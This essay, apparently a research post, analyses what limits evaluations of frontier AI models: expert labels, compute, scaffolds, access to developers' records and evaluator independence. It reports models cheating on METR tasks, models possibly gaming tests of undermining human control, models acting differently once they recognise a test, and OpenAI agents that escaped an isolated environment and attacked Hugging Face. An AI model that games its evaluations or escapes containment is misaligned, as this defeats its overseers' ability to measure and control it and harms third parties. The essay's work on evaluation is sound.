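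The method suits work in which progress is regular and easy to verify, but much research has neither quality. It also stops working once an agent is better value at every budget, because there is no crossing point. METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out, so the low horizons may already be out of date.

### Deciding when the tests run out

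OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached Critical, the highest level on its scale of cyber risk. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level. The August statement required much less evidence, because a developer can say that it hasn't ruled out an ability without showing that the model has it. If a policy requires precautions at that point, the developer can take them before its evaluators have finished, instead of waiting for the labels needed to prove the ability.

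Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic would cross it when its AI lets it make two years of progress in one year. By then, it plans to be monitoring its own AI development closely and to have made its models harder to steal. The plan leaves open how anyone would know that the company had reached the threshold.

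METR's post on the expenditure horizon cites the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, and 4 of 18 thought it could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its tools. Surveys like this cost little to run and draw on knowledge outsiders lack, but people can easily misjudge what they would have achieved without AI.

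Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 included a review by METR (2026). METR had ten business days of access to the model and used five tasks, including a low-budget version of the NanoGPT contest and a set of philosophical arguments to assess. METR described the evaluation as preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads. Its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, as the company acknowledges, and they may overstate Claude's share. But if the models had wrongly credited Claude with even 2% of the work it didn't lead, the February figure would have been at least about 2%. If their error rate stayed the same, such errors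 explain little of the rise.

The error rate may have changed, though. By August, Claude was probably writing more of the plans and reports that the raters read, which could make work directed by people look as if Claude had led it. Anthropic could check by having researchers rate a random sample of the same work each month. Until then, forecasts that extend the index into 2027 depend on an AI judge whose errors nobody outside the company has measured.

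OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents independently completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. The answers show how much researchers value the agents, but not whether the agents' work is correct. OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% aren't comparable, because an agent can complete many tasks in a project that a person leads.

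Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models had reached the company's threshold. It invited METR to check, and METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post by thezvi, reports METR's estimate that in October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

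The best guess therefore falls exactly on the threshold, and the range extends well to both sides. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. But METR attributes only about 80% of the speed-up to AI, according to 80,000 Hours. If AI supplied 80% of the extra year of progress, it enabled Anthropic to make 1.8 years of progress in one year, just under the threshold. Another way of dividing up the credit could give a different answer. More test questions would narrow the range but wouldn't settle which way of counting applies under the policy.

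### How independent is the evidence?

OpenAI and Anthropic choose what to measure and publish in their own reports, so outsiders have to take much of what they report on trust. METR's reviews are more independent, but the companies control METR's access and often some of the text. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic did not pay for the review of Opus 5.5, but it could edit METR's draft before METR approved the final version.

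METR had more freedom in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), because none of the four companies covered could veto the text. But each company could remove information about itself, and could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR also admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly supported nor very relevant to its conclusions, and that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions.

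METR's deepest access for the investigation was at Anthropic, and included about 15 interviews and test scores for unreleased models. In return, Anthropic could redact anything in the roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that its conclusions depended on redacted material, but readers can't check the reasoning.

The main finding is awkward for Anthropic's earlier claim to be below the threshold, which makes it more credible that METR reached the finding freely. But the finding is also partly in the company's interest, because rapid progress appeals to investors, though it may worry regulators, and Anthropic had recently gone public.

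### Planning a labelling budget

The procedure below combines these organisations' practices with some inferences from small-sample statistics. Suppose a hospital wants a model to answer questions about drug interactions, and a pharmacist needs 15 minutes to check each answer, which costs $17.50.

The hospital should first specify the decision that the result will inform. Here, it will let the model answer without supervision only if the model's error rate is below 5%. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly link thresholds to precautions in their published practice.

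The hospital should then decide which mistakes it can tolerate. METR reports the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, partly because measuring 99% reliability would take many more tasks. These organisations don't describe how to turn a tolerance into a number of labels for a particular decision, so the label counts here are inferred from the statistics. If the hospital accepts a 5% risk of approving a model whose true error rate is 5%, and wants an 80% chance of approving one whose rate is 2.5%, it needs about 384 labels, which cost $6,700. To have the same chance of approving a model with a 4% error rate, it would need about 2,740 labels, which cost $48,000.

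Since labels are most useful when a model is close to the threshold, the hospital should buy them in stages. It could start by having 100 answers labeled and approve the model if all are right, because a model with a 5% error rate would get all 100 right less than 1% of the time. If 15 or more are wrong, it can reject the model immediately. With 1 to 14 errors, it continues until 384 answers are labeled. Stockfish's developers stop tests early in this way, but applying the method to expert labels is an inference. METR does something similar with individual answers by having people review the runs that software has flagged.

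The hospital also needs questions that the model's developer has never seen. Evaluators commonly hold material back. METR adjusts its set-up on one group of tasks and measures the model on another, and it requires companies that run open models for it not to keep data from its private tasks. Epoch AI withholds some FrontierMath solutions from OpenAI. The number of questions to hold back depends on how small an inflation in the score the hospital wants to detect. If a model scores 95% on the public questions, a reserve of 100 would reliably reveal inflation only of about seven points or more.

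Finally, the hospital should write down what it will do if the result is inconclusive. With 384 labels, 12 or fewer errors would justify approval, and 27 or more would show that the error rate is probably above 5%. If there are 13 to 26 errors, unsupervised use should wait, because an undetected error could harm a patient. This rule is an inference, but OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra is a precedent for acting on an inconclusive result.

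In the meantime, the hospital could use the model with a pharmacist checking every answer. Those checks would supply more labels as part of ordinary work, though the pharmacists should record their own answers before seeing the model's so that it doesn't influence them. The hospital should also limit how many labels it will collect, because if the true error rate is almost exactly 5%, no practical number of labels will show whether it is above or below 5%.

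## Are labels really the scarcest input?

Labels limit some evaluations of frontier models, but others run short of computing, clear scoring rules or access first. The case for labels as the general limit runs as follows:

1. A more precise score takes more gold labels.
2. AI judges can replace at most half of those labels when the tested model is at least as good as the judge.
3. On the hardest tasks the labels have to come from experts, who are few and expensive.
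4. Labels therefore limit how well anyone can evaluate frontier models.

The claim about precision is sound, but it covers only the error from testing a limited sample of items. The limit on AI judges has been proved, but the proof assumes that the answers experts label are chosen at random. The claim about experts holds for treatment plans and most research proofs, but not for work that a program can grade.

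Even where all three claims hold, the conclusion follows only if the other inputs are plentiful. The test is whether spending money on more labels would improve a given measurement more than spending the same amount on something else.

### Computing and set-up

Running a model is cheap when its answers are short. In First Proof's second round, grading a proof written by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro would have cost about 70 times as much as generating it. On agent tasks, running the agent can cost more than grading its work, because an agent may work for many hours and a program often checks the result.

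Epoch AI's runs of GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős cost more than $220,000. Lean checked the proofs, so experts had to review only the 68 formal statements. If each review took half an hour, which is a guess, and experts were paid $70 an hour, the reviews would cost $2,380, or about 1% of the computing cost. Extra computing also raised the number of solved conjectures from two to five, while extra reviewers could only have caught faulty statements.

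Investigating a developer's records can use even more computing, because evaluators now read much of the material with AI agents. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices in October 2026, up 62% in a month. The 90th-percentile researcher used $23,000 worth a day. Six evaluators who used agents that heavily would use about $5.8 million worth of computing over 42 eight-hour days. Their own time would cost $302,400 at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the NanoGPT contest.

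Evaluators often don't pay list prices. According to METR's *Featured Research*, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (the units in which developers bill for model use). This saves METR money, but it means the company under test influences how much testing METR can do.

Compute can limit an evaluation even when the test has an answer key. When Epoch AI compared companies that host open models, it ran GPQA-Diamond only four times per company to save money. More runs would have reduced the noise at no extra labeling cost, because the answer key already existed.

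High running costs also weaken AI judges. A judge saves labels by grading many extra answers, which the tested model first has to produce. Suppose one run costs c and one gold label costs g. From the formula for judge-corrected scores, it follows that producing extra answers for the judge saves money only if

c / g < ρ² / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the gold labels. When the judge is no better than the model, ρ² is at most one half and the right-hand side is at most 1. The judge is then worth using only if a run costs less than a label, even if the judge itself is free. If a run costs a hundredth as much as a label, the best mix of labels and judged answers cuts the total bill by about 40%. If it costs a quarter as much, the saving is 10%. An evaluator who pays $300 for each run and $35 for each label should simply have experts label every run.

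The engineering around a model can matter more than computing power or labels. Epoch AI found that changing the *scaffold*, the software that operates an agent and gives it tools, changed scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. A score of 75% on the test's 500 tasks has a margin of error of about four points, so the scaffold can change a score by more than chance does. MiniMax, a model developer, reports that scores on another agent test, tau-bench, differed by 23 percentage points depending on which programming interface connected the model to the test. Some hosting companies also returned errors or cut-off answers, which lowered a model's score when Epoch AI counted them as failures. Experts could have confirmed that those answers were wrong, but their labels would not have shown that the model could do better.

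### What counts as a success

METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, horizons doubled about every seven months over six years. At that rate, the highest estimate is more than two and a half years of progress ahead of the lowest. Even if progress is now twice as fast, the difference is well over a year.

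More labels of the same kind wouldn't settle which figure is right. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at eight-hour tasks, with 60 honest successes, 20 honest failures and 20 passes by cheating. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the evaluator drops those runs, and 80% if cheating counts as success. On the simplified curve used earlier, with β equal to 1, these rates correspond to horizons of 12, 24 and 32 hours. With 10,000 attempts in the same proportions, the evaluator would get the same three horizons, each with a narrower margin of error.

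Each rule for scoring runs in which a model cheated makes a different assumption about how it would have done without cheating. Counting the runs as failures assumes it would have failed every time, and dropping them assumes it would have succeeded about as often as it did in its other runs. An evaluator could find out by closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks, which takes engineering work and compute.

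A test can also be scored correctly and still measure the wrong thing. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can mark as success or failure, and so overestimate what AI can do in messier real work. He relies partly on internal data from OpenAI, which estimates that agents completed 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours in October, up from 13% in March. Even the lowest reading for GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same simplified curve, implies success on about 65% of six-hour tasks. The comparison is rough, because the two organisations used different tasks and many of the task lengths are estimates. But if Naam is right, adding more clear-cut tasks would make the results more precise without reducing the overestimate.

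For some risks, nobody has agreed on what to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on tests of such behaviour, but she finds it hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game those tests.

Leaked items cause a similar error. Epoch AI warns that an agent with web access may find the original dataset, or a site that reposts parts of it, so evaluators have to keep updating a list of blocked sites. If a model's true accuracy is 60% and it looks up the answers to a tenth of the items, it scores 64%. Doubling the number of items won't correct this if the new ones leak at the same rate. A model that recognises a test may also change its behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that this can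 lead evaluators to overestimate or underestimate how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use.

### Access to models and records

Outside evaluators can't label what they aren't allowed to see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. More experts could have examined the report's reasoning more closely, but they still couldn't have compared it with records they hadn't been given.

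Anthropic has since further expanded outside evaluators' access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Customer data and the models' architecture remain off limits. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers conduct narrow investigations and need permission to publish.

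OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, on tighter terms. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR's first assessment covers a single large training run. Transluce, a research lab, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own safety tests. Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly work against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview.

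Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer.

Good access doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted "had multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

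### Do the other limits come back to labels?

A defender of the original argument can reply that several of these are still label problems, because someone has to judge what happened. The investigation of an incident in July 2026 supports this reply. OpenAI's agents had escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI first gave three outside researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice, for six days in all. The added access gave them more material than they could read. Mother Jones reports that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three. Some of the computing that evaluators buy therefore substitutes for expert judgement they can't get.

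The reply also weakens Naam's objection. Test makers prefer clear-cut tasks largely because a program can label the results. If expert grading were cheap, they could use messier tasks, and the gap between tests and real work would probably shrink. Leaked questions also increase the need for labels, since every replacement question needs a new answer key.

The claim that labels are the scarcest input holds up less well for cheating. Testing one model on METR's suite takes 1,368 runs. If an expert needed half an hour to check each run for cheating, labelling them all would cost about $48,000 at $70 an hour. Long runs would take longer to read, and experts would miss some cheating. But even perfect labels would only identify the runs that involved cheating, and METR would still have to choose between the three ways of counting them.

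The reply doesn't hold for access, because a developer can withhold its records no matter how many experts are available to read them. It also doesn't hold for most of the computing bill in FrontierMath Erdős, where Lean had already made proofs cheap to check.

Skilled evaluators may be scarcer than labels. According to Business Standard, METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised. These researchers design tasks, look for cheating, interpret records and choose scoring rules, and labelling is only part of that work. If "label" covered all of it, labels would be the scarcest input in almost any evaluation, and knowing that would not help anyone decide what to spend money on.

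With "label" in its narrower sense of a verdict on an answer, the limit depends on the type of task:

| Task type | Input that limits it most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions with an answer key | New, correct questions that models haven't seen | Grading costs almost nothing, but FrontierMath's fourth tier reached saturation in fourteen months |
| Open-ended professional work | Expert grading | EuroExec took over 4,000 hours for six models, and every new model needs more |
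| Long agent tasks | Computing, and a rule for scoring cheating | A program can often check the result, but a single run can cost hundreds or thousands of dollars |
| Rare failures | Reliable verdicts on very large numbers of outputs | Showing that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 trials takes about 30,000 trials without one |
| Superhuman research | Computing for formal mathematics; elsewhere, any source of correct verdicts | Lean can check a proof that nobody can read, but most fields have no such checker |
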